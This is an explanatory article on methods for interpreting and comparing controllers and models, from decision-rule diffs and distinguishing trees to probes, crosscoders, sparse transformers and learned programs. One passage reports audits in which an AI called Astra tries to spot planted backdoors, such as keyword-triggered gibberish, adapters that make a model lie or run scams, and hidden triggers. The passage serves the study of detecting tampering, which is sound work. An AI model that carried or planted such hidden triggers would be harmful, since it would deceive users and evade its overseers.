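*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) uses rules to describe where two binary classifiers differ. Its method, DeltaXplainer, combines the two models' training data and labels each point "same" or "different" depending on whether the models' outputs match. It then fits a decision tree to these labels and keeps only the branches that predict "different". Finally, it merges repeated tests on a variable, so that "above 10, at least 30 and at most 50" becomes "between 30 and 50".

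In one experiment, Rida and colleagues trained two models to decide on loans, the second on the first model's data plus new data in which they had raised the applicants' age, salary and education level. DeltaXplainer described the differences between the models in four rules. The first covers applicants with a salary above 170,825, an education level above 9.17 and an age of at most 129.6, who make up 2% of the data. The impossible ages come from the artificial shift and are a clue to why the models differ.

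Rida and colleagues then tested three kinds of change on real data. They added slight noise to some variables, shuffled the values of variables, or shifted some variables by a fixed amount. The table shows the averages over ten runs when each leaf had to contain at least 1% of the data.

| Change in the new data | Accuracy | Real differences among those predicted | Real differences found | Rules |
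|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 95% | 52% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Shuffled values | 60% | 57% | 51% | 30.3 |
| Fixed shift | 96% | 86% | 82% | 7.5 |

The method worked well for the abrupt shift but missed three quarters of the differences that slight noise caused. The 95% accuracy in that row means little, because a tree that always predicted "same" would also score highly. Allowing smaller leaves helped only a little. With no minimum leaf size, the tree found 39% of the differences but needed about 62 rules. When each leaf had to contain at least 10% of the data, the method produced no rules for slight noise even though the models differed, so an empty list of rules doesn't show that the models are the same.

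For a controller, the procedure needs a few additions:

1. Run the old and the new controller, and pool the states they visit. New behaviour may lead to states that the old controller never reached.
2. Look up both controllers' actions in every state.
3. Report the share of differences separately for the old controller's states and the new controller's.
4. Fit a small tree whose labels include the direction of the change, such as "same", "left became right" and "right became left".
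5. Test the rules on new runs, and report how many of the real differences they cover.
6. Run the new controller again with the old actions restored in one of the regions, to see how much that change affects the return.

The last step is important because many of the differences may be between nearly equal actions and hardly affect the return.

### Comparing two trees exactly

If both controllers are decision trees, or have been translated exactly into trees, a computer can find every difference between them without sampling. *An Approach to Evaluating Learning Algorithms for Decision Trees* (Xiao, Nguena Timo and colleagues, 2020) combines two trees into a third, called a distinguishing tree, to compare a learned tree with the tree that generated its training data. The method follows both trees down at once and records the result of every test. If one tree tests something that the other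 has already tested, the method reuses the recorded result. When it reaches a leaf in both trees, it compares the two actions.

Here are two invented controllers for a car:

```
old:  road wet?
          yes: brake
          no:  speed > 50?
                   yes: coast
                   no:  accelerate

new:  speed > 50?
          yes: brake
          no:  road wet?
                   yes: brake
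                   no:  accelerate
```

The texts look quite different, since the first test has changed and the tree has been rearranged around it. The combined tree shows how little of this matters:

| Road wet? | Speed > 50? | Old | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | brake | brake |
| yes | no | brake | brake |
| no | yes | coast | brake |
| no | no | accelerate | accelerate |

The two controllers differ only on a dry road at more than 50, where the new one brakes instead of coasting. An engineer can then count how often this case occurs in practice.

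Listing every possible input would also work for such a small example, but 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations. The combined tree needs at most one leaf for each pair of leaves in the original trees, so two trees with 32 leaves each give at most 1,024. Xiao and colleagues define their method for features with two values. When trees instead test numbers against different thresholds, the program also has to discard impossible paths. For example, if the new tree tested for a speed above 60, no input could fail the old test and pass the new one.

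The result is exact for the trees. If the trees are surrogates for the networks, it gives the exact change between the surrogates but is still only limited evidence of how the networks changed.

### A later version of the MountainCar policy

Formulas allow an exact comparison too. Suppose further training raised the constant in the first score of the MountainCar policy by 0.4 and changed nothing else:

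```
old: y0 = 0.969*p - 30.830*v + 0.575    (push left)
new: y0 = 0.969*p - 30.830*v + 0.975    (push left)
```

The text shows that the new policy favours pushing left, but not where this changes the action. At position −0.5, the score for left is now 0.4905 − 30.830v, and the score for right is still 0.4355 + 8.237v. The two scores are equal at v ≈ 0.001, so the policy now switches there instead of at about −0.009. At this position, the car now pushes left when it is at rest or moving right very slowly.

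The switching velocity rises by the same amount, 0.4 / 39.067 or about 0.010, at every position where the choice is between left and right. Three positions from the range in which a run can start illustrate the effect:

| Position | Old switching velocity | New switching velocity | Old action at rest | New action at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.013 | −0.003 | push right | push right |
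| −0.5 | −0.009 | 0.001 | push right | push left |
| −0.4 | −0.004 | 0.006 | push right | push left |

The new policy pushes left when the car starts from rest anywhere to the right of about −0.53. This also removes the fault at −0.4, where the old policy kept pushing right and the car stayed on the slope. In a calculated run from −0.4, the car now rolls left to about −0.9, swings back to about 0.24, rolls to the left-hand wall and reaches the flag after roughly 150 steps.

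A comparison of the texts would correctly show a single changed number but give no information about the fault. It could also show changes that don't affect behavior. For example, adding 0.4 to the constants in all three scores would leave every action the same, because the policy's choice depends only on which score is largest.

### Tests with a known answer

The best way to test a comparison is to plant a change and see whether the method finds it. Towell and Shavlik did this with an artificial problem of classifying robots by six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. They took the correct rules and damaged them, for example by deleting a condition or adding an unnecessary one. They then wrote the damaged rules into a network, trained it on correctly labelled examples and extracted its rules. For the simpler of two classification rules, they recovered the original exactly after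 four of five kinds of damage, and with a few useless conditions after the fifth. For the harder one, the network couldn't learn the training examples after 7 of 15 kinds of damage, so there was no correct rule to extract. Whenever the extracted rules classified every robot correctly, they were the right rules.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had two copies of the language model GPT-4o label texts as safe or unsafe. They told one copy, "Alice", to treat weapons as safe and the other, "Bob", to treat drugs as safe. They described each text by which of 483 concepts it contained, fitted a simple model to each copy's labels, and listed the concepts that only one of the two fitted models used. The concepts unique to Alice's model were all about drugs, and those unique to Bob's were all about weapons, so the comparison recovered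 the difference in their instructions.

This was a favourable test, since the difference was large and matched the concepts closely. When the annotators were five ordinary language models, the fitted models predicted 71% to 83% of labels correctly on one dataset. Models with errors that large could identify a broad difference in what two annotators object to, but not measure a small one.

Oesterling and colleagues also check whether a difference in the rules corresponds to a difference in behaviour. They take the texts that one group of people labelled unsafe and another labelled safe, and calculate the share covered by a rule unique to the first group but by no shared rule. A low share can mean that the unique rules only redescribe texts on which the groups agree, as they found in some of their comparisons. An engineer can compare two controllers in the same way, by checking how many of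 the real differences in action are covered by rules that appear for only one controller.

In their audits, Goworek and colleagues at the Turing Institute tested whether Astra could find a planted change from the weights alone. Astra received the weights of two models as plain text and had to pick the one that someone had tampered with, without running code or using either model. Two of the tests used small language models with 190 million weights, which had learned to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. The others used adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a language model behaves.

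| Planted change | Correct choices by Astra |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Poisoned examples in extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that makes the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning settings |

Guessing would be right half the time. It would get at least 23 out of 32 answers right in only about 1% of attempts, but at least 7 out of 10 in about 17%, so the score of 7 out of 10 is weak evidence, as Goworek and colleagues acknowledge. The results for hidden triggers are no better than chance.

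The perfect score came from the easier comparison, between the clean model and the one poisoned throughout its training. Those two were trained separately, so they differed a lot. The model poisoned at the end was the clean model plus a little extra training, which made small changes across all the weights. An engineer comparing a controller before and after training usually faces this second case.

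Even when Astra chose correctly, it never identified what the tampering did. In the first test, it noticed that some rare symbols had trained weights in one model but looked untouched in the other, and wrongly concluded that these symbols were the trigger. The symbols probably came from the gibberish, which could contain any symbol. In the second test, it mostly concluded, also wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop writing early.

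Comparing the models' outputs could reveal what the tampering did, but only if the test texts included the keyword. Without it, the clean and poisoned models might give nearly the same answers on thousands of texts. A change in a controller can likewise go unnoticed if the new behaviour depends on a state that neither version reaches in the test runs.

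## Choosing between translation and other ways of understanding a controller

A change that no test run reveals is still present in the network's weights, which is one reason many researchers study the inside of a network instead of translating it. Others avoid the problem by using a readable controller from the start. The table compares these approaches with the two kinds of translation. "Executable" means someone can use the result to work out the controller's action in a new state.

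| Method | Executable | Covers the whole controller | Describes the internal computation | How to test it | Scale reached | Before-and-after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | yes | yes, with errors | no | compare actions with the network's | Atari players, simulated robots | only for changes larger than the surrogates' errors |
| Exact translation | yes | yes, within its domain | partly | check the conversion | small networks with few inputs | exact |
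| Saliency map | no | no, one image at a time | no | change the scene and watch the behaviour | Atari players | weak |
| Probe with interventions | no | no, only chosen concepts | partly | change internal values and watch the behaviour | game players, language models | yes, for the chosen concepts |
| Sparse autoencoder | no | partly | partly | force a feature on or off | commercial language models | only after matching features |
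| Circuit tracing | no | no, one prompt at a time | yes, approximately | force a feature on or off | commercial language models | prompt by prompt |
| Crosscoder | no | partly | partly | check that a feature is really missing from one model | language models with billions of weights | yes, its main purpose |
| Weight-sparse network | on one task at a time | no | yes, on that task | delete everything outside the circuit | tens of millions of non-zero weights | untested |
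| Controller learned or written as code | yes | yes | yes | run it | games, simulated robots, factory schedules | exact |

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over the image that a network receives. Its brightest areas affect the network's output most. One way to make a map is to blur each small patch of the image in turn and measure how much the action scores change. Nobody has to choose features or train anything, so a saliency map is often the quickest way to get a first impression of a network that plays from pixels.

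In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing networks that 11 papers had based on these maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the network's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. They then tested some typical claims on networks they had trained themselves. In Breakout, the map was bright around a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggests that the network had learned to aim the ball through the gap. If so, the gap should stay equally bright when the whole wall moves sideways. Instead, the brightness depended heavily on where the gap was on the screen, decreasing when the wall moved left and increasing when it moved right.

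In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways during play, for example by fixing it at one number or replacing it with random ones. The maps looked much the same each time, but the network played noticeably worse when the score changed erratically. The maps therefore correctly showed that the score affects the network, but they didn't show which changes to the score were harmful. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring a network but not for explaining it.

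A map can still help an engineer fit a tree. If it keeps highlighting an object that the feature list omits, the engineer can add that object and see whether the tree then matches the network more closely. Bastani and colleagues' feature list for Pong, for example, omitted the opponent's paddle.

### Probes and interventions

A saliency map shows which parts of the input matter. A probe is a small model that tests whether a network's internal values contain a particular piece of information. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to test whether a network that plays Sokoban plans ahead. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid and can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had learned by trial and error and had no built-in simulator for trying out moves.

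In each of its three main layers, the network keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues guessed that a network with a plan would store, for each square, the direction in which a box will next leave it, if one ever does. They made a similar guess about the player's own movements. Their probe has 32 weights for each of the five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never). It scores each answer by the dot product w · g, where w is the list of weights for that answer and g is the list of numbers for the square, and picks the answer with the highest score. The network's later moves show which answer was right. These probes predicted the moves far better than probes that saw only the board, so these numbers contain information about the network's future moves in a simple form.

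A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues changed the stored plan. Adding an answer's weights w to g raises the probe's score for that answer by w · w, so it should make the network act as if that answer were true. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to reach the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route from a box to its target. The network normally takes the short route. They added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

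| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random weights are an important control because they sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between sets. The evidence is strongest for the third layer, where the difference is more than 70 percentage points for both kinds of route.

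When the network had to stand still for five steps before its first move, the probes' predictions became more accurate, which suggests that it used the time to improve its plan. Pictures of the plan show it growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A decision tree fitted to the network's moves would reveal none of this. It would have to imitate the results of a search without searching, and an engineer couldn't use it to find out where the network plans to push a box ten moves from now.

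Probes have the opposite weakness. Nobody could play Sokoban from these two sets of answers without the network to supply the values. Probes also reveal only what someone thought to look for. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, because the network may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

Bush and colleagues also used probes to compare the network at different points in training. They saved a copy every million steps for the first 50 million steps and trained new probes on each one. Extra computing time reliably helped only the copies whose plans the probes could read well. This is only a correlation, but it shows how probes can help identify when an ability appeared, even if it is hard to see in individual moves.

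### Sparse autoencoders, circuits and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to look for concepts in a model without naming them in advance. It learns to rewrite the model's internal values as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. People then work out what each feature means from the inputs that activate it. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with about 34 million features on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they forced it to a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. The features can be used to describe a model's internal values, but they don't show how the model computes one feature from another.

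Circuit tracing tries to fill this gap by mapping the connections between features that led to a particular output. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Such an experiment confirms only one route through the model for one question. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, point out that the method doesn't fully explain how attention heads select the positions they attend to, and that the connections between features are clear only when researchers trace them for a single prompt. Earlier circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features are also no easier to read than the weights of a small controller, since they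 had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections, according to the same paper.

A crosscoder learns one list of features for two models and gives each feature a separate set of output weights for each model. If a feature's weights are large for the new model and close to zero for the old one, the feature seems to be new. The units of the two models don't have to be in the same order, so a crosscoder avoids one of the problems with comparing weights directly.

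The results still need checking, because part of an apparent difference between two models can come from the method used to compare them, as with two separately fitted trees. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the original version of the language model Gemma 2 2B with the version trained for conversation. With the usual training method, many features that seemed to exist only in the chat version were present in both, because the penalty for using features had pushed one model's weights to zero. A different way of limiting the number of features largely solved this. Several of the features that remained specific to the chat version were related to refusing requests.

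### Training a network to have few connections

All the methods so far start with a network that has already been trained. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a way to train transformers to be easier to read. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with all the weights and keep fewer as training goes on, ending with about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allow only about a quarter of the units to be active at once. Since each unit has just a few connections, the network can't easily spread a concept over many units.

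The models learned to continue Python code. To measure how readable they were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. They held every unit outside the circuit at its average value and required an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Deleting only the circuit ruined performance on the task, so the model depends on it.

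One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Rewritten as a program, it is:

```
for each earlier position:
    is_quote = 1 if a string opens here, otherwise 0
    type     = +1 for a double quote, -1 for a single quote
find the position where is_quote is 1 and copy its type
if type > 0: close with a double quote
otherwise:   close with a single quote
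```

Two units in the first layer calculate `is_quote` and `type`. In layer 10, one attention head uses `is_quote` to find the quote's position and copies `type` from there. Each line of this program corresponds to a part of the network, unlike the lines of a surrogate.

Another circuit shows how a reader can use such a description to predict failures. The model has to end a simple list with `]` and a list inside another list with `]]`. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 symbols, one open bracket averages 0.1 and two average 0.2, so the model answers correctly. After 20 symbols, two open brackets also average 0.1, so the model wrongly treats the nested list as a simple one. A stray bracket in an earlier comment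 should cause the opposite mistake. Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and then produced them in the complete model. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted also takes an average, but it compares it with the start marker's share of the text, which cancels out the text's length.

These circuits come from sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

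The readings also cover very little of each model. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The corresponding components for bracket counting have 283, and parts left out of the description add 1,217 more. An engineer who understands how a circuit performs one task may not know what the same units do in other tasks.

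This method doesn't directly explain an already trained network. Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside an existing one, with extra layers that convert internal values between the two. When they changed the sparse model's internal value for quotation type and converted that change, the existing model became much more likely to use the other quotation mark. They call these results preliminary. A hundredfold increase in computation might be practical for a small controller, but their experiments used only language models.

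### Learning a program directly from reward

An engineer who hasn't trained a network yet can instead train a readable program from the start. This is difficult because training normally improves a controller through many small adjustments, while adding or removing an `if` statement is a sudden change. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) handle this in *DiPRL* by training a mixture of programs. Each program has a probability, and the mixture's action depends on all of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then gradually adjust the probabilities and the numbers in the conditions.

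In the end, someone has to pick one program, and this can go badly wrong. If the chosen program has a probability of 60%, the other 40% of the mixture disappears, even though the training relied on it. On a task in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, an earlier method's mixture scored 363. The program extracted from it scored −506, and further training only raised this to −224. DiPRL therefore adds a penalty during training, based on the entropy of the probabilities:

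```
H = -(p1 * log p1 + p2 * log p2 + ...)
```

H is 0.69 when two programs each have a probability of 50%, 0.06 when the probabilities are 99% and 1%, and zero when only one program is left. Hu and colleagues prove that keeping only the most likely program loses at most H of the probability, so the loss is small when H is small. On the maze task, DiPRL's final program scored 220, less than the earlier method's mixture but far more than the program extracted from that mixture.

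The table compares these programs with networks trained by PPO and with trees that VIPER fitted to those networks. The scores are averages over three training runs, and higher is better.

| Task | PPO network | VIPER tree | DiPRL program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500.0 | 500.0 | 500.0 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −62.6 | −67.8 | −79.9 |
| MountainCar | −98.6 | −97.1 | −110.8 |
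| DoorKey (finding a key to open a door) | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| LunarLander | 283.1 | 164.3 | 260.2 |
| Two-legged robot with hurdles | −780.4 | −1,107.5 | 723.9 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | −657.0 | −996.5 | 220.3 |

On the first five tasks, the programs never beat the networks but usually came close. Learning directly worked better than translating on DoorKey and LunarLander, and worse on Acrobot and MountainCar. On the two robot tasks, the networks themselves failed. Hu and colleagues say these tasks are known to be hard for plain PPO, so a better training method might produce a network that does well on them.

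The CartPole program has a single condition. Rearranged slightly, it is:

```
if 0.31*position + 2.1*speed + 6.6*angle + 2.3*turning_speed < -0.16:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

The program moves the cart in the direction the pole is falling, and also accounts for the cart's position and speed. A program for a harder task can contain several such conditions, each with a weight for every feature. Hu and colleagues haven't tested whether people can follow these programs and leave that to future work.

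*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026), by the same team, applies a related idea to factories, where a set of jobs must be processed on a set of machines as quickly as possible. Factories often use simple rules for this, such as starting the shortest operation first. The paper's method, ProRL, searches for a program that switches between five such rules according to the state of the factory. It makes random changes to the program's structure, tunes the numbers in each version, and keeps the best. The table shows how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones.

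| | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 50 jobs, 15 machines | 100 jobs, 20 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single rule | 17.7% | 15.5% | 7.7% |
| PPO network that switches between rules | 17.0% | 14.0% | 7.1% |
| ProRL program | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| Best network that builds the schedule itself | 6.5% | 2.7% | 1.7% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because both controllers choose among the same rules. The program performed clearly better and took less than a third of the time to train. The bottom row shows that restricting the choice to known rules worsens results on the smaller problems. Hu and colleagues ran the search separately for each set of jobs, so each program describes how to schedule that set and may not suit new jobs. They allowed at most four levels of conditions, partly because large programs are hard for people to understand.

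### Code that a language model writes and revises

A language model can also write the controller as ordinary code and keep improving it. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) calls this "heuristic learning". He had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write a program for a game, run it, study the records and videos of its failures, edit the code and try again. The program played the game without a neural network.

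In the full Atari version of Breakout, the program's score rose from 387 to 507, 839 and finally 864, the maximum. At 387 it returned the ball reliably, but the ball had settled into a loop that no longer hit any bricks. Codex added a rule that makes the paddle hit the ball off-centre after a long time without points, which raised the score to 507. Later this rule became a problem, because it pulled the paddle away when only a few bricks remained. One of the last changes was, in condensed form:

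```
if score >= 432:
    offset = offset * min(1, steps_until_ball_arrives / 8)
```

Here a before-and-after comparison is both exact and informative. Once the first wall of bricks is gone, the paddle's offset shrinks during the last eight steps before the ball arrives. For example, an offset of 12 pixels falls to 6 by the time the ball is four steps away. A reader still has to run the program to find out whether the change helps.

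Weng then ran the procedure on 57 Atari games, six times each, without human guidance. On a scale where 1 is a human player's score, programs that read the screen had a median of 0.32 after about a million steps in each game, well above PPO at that stage. After roughly ten million steps, their median was 0.81, compared with 0.88 and 0.92 for two versions of PPO. PPO was much better on some games, including Road Runner and Video Pinball. Counting game steps favours the programs because it leaves out the computation Codex used to read records and write code.

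In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long sequences of correct moves, one program scored 400 points by replaying 86 fixed blocks of actions while hardly reacting to the screen. Its code is readable, so a reader can see that it has not learned to play the game in general.

Other programs are hard to follow because they do so much computation. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Codex produced a walking rhythm and then added short-term planning. The controller scored about 6,000, a score Weng considers typical of deep reinforcement learning. Before every action, one version simulates 48 possible sequences of corrections, each eight steps long, for a total of 384 simulated steps. A reader can see from the code how the controller scores its plans, but could not work out its next action by hand.

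An exact list of changes to the code is less useful if every rule affects all the others. Weng warns that a system that only adds rules and never simplifies them becomes a "big ball of mud" that nobody dares to change, so he told Codex to simplify the program after each new best score and check that it still played as well.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for avoiding opaque models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation that always matched the model could replace it, and that people can't rely on a less faithful one when the stakes are high because it is wrong in some cases. She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful features. One of her examples is a short list of rules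 about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

Her first argument fits the power grid tree, which lasted longer than the network it learned from but often disagreed with it. Deploying that tree, after proper testing, would make more sense than keeping the network and using the tree to explain it. Results on classic control tasks support her second argument, since small programs often do almost as well as networks there.

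However, a network can help find the readable model. Verma and colleagues' search found a program that could complete the harder racing track only when it had a trained network to imitate. Training a network and then replacing it with its translation is compatible with Rudin's advice, so the disagreement is mainly about cases where the replacement performs clearly worse or where nobody can find one.

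Recognising handwritten digits may be such a case. The networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote for this task were right only 50% of the time, but Goworek and colleagues gave Astra no images to learn from. Each time, it designed detectors for strokes, loops and bars, then compared their outputs with several imagined versions of each digit. The networks recognised 74% to 86% of the 0s and 1s, but only 17% to 23% of the 9s. Astra did just as well with digits turned on their side, so it probably wasn't recalling the weights of an existing network.

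The 50% score is weak evidence against readable models, because Astra had to work from general knowledge. A fairer comparison is between the average images (82%) and the trained network (97%), which both used 60,000 examples. The ten average images are a readable model, since anyone can see what each new image is compared with, but they make more than five times as many mistakes as the trained network. A better readable model may exist, and Rudin herself recommends networks that justify their decisions by pointing to similar parts of known images. Such networks are easier to question, but they are not short programs.

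Weng accepts the same limit. He can't imagine a coding agent solving ImageNet, a large collection of photographs to classify, in pure Python without a neural network. For robots, he suggests using small networks to recognise objects and code to decide what to do. This resembles the trees that play Atari games from a list of objects.

### Which method for which question

If the network doesn't exist yet and the inputs are a modest number of meaningful quantities, a program, either learned or written by hand, is worth trying first. If it isn't good enough within a set limit on time and computation, the engineer can train a network. The failed program still provides a baseline, and the network can then serve as a teacher for a better program.

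When someone has to approve an existing network, an exact translation is the most useful result if the network is small enough. For a larger network, the engineer can fit a surrogate and consider deploying that in place of the network. If the network itself has to be used, direct tests of its behaviour are better evidence of safety than anything proved about the surrogate.

To explain a single action, an engineer can start with the relevant branch of a surrogate or, for image inputs, a saliency map. Either will suggest a cause, such as an obstacle on the left. The engineer can then remove the obstacle in a simulator and see whether the network acts differently. This test provides the actual evidence, and the engineer can run it even when no readable form of the network exists.

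Probes are suited to questions about what a controller will do later, as long as the engineer can say what the plan would consist of. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing are more suitable when nobody knows which concepts to look for, but they take much more work, and the examples here come from language models. For a controller with a dozen inputs and a few hundred weights, trying an exact translation first would be easier.

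To find out what further training changed, the engineer should usually run both networks on the same states and fit a small tree to the differences. A crosscoder is an option for large language models, whose possible inputs are too varied to sample well. It may find a new feature even if no test would have triggered the new behaviour, but the engineer still has to find an input that activates the feature to learn what it does. If both versions are code, it is natural to compare the text first, then run both programs from the same starting states to see which edits affect their actions.
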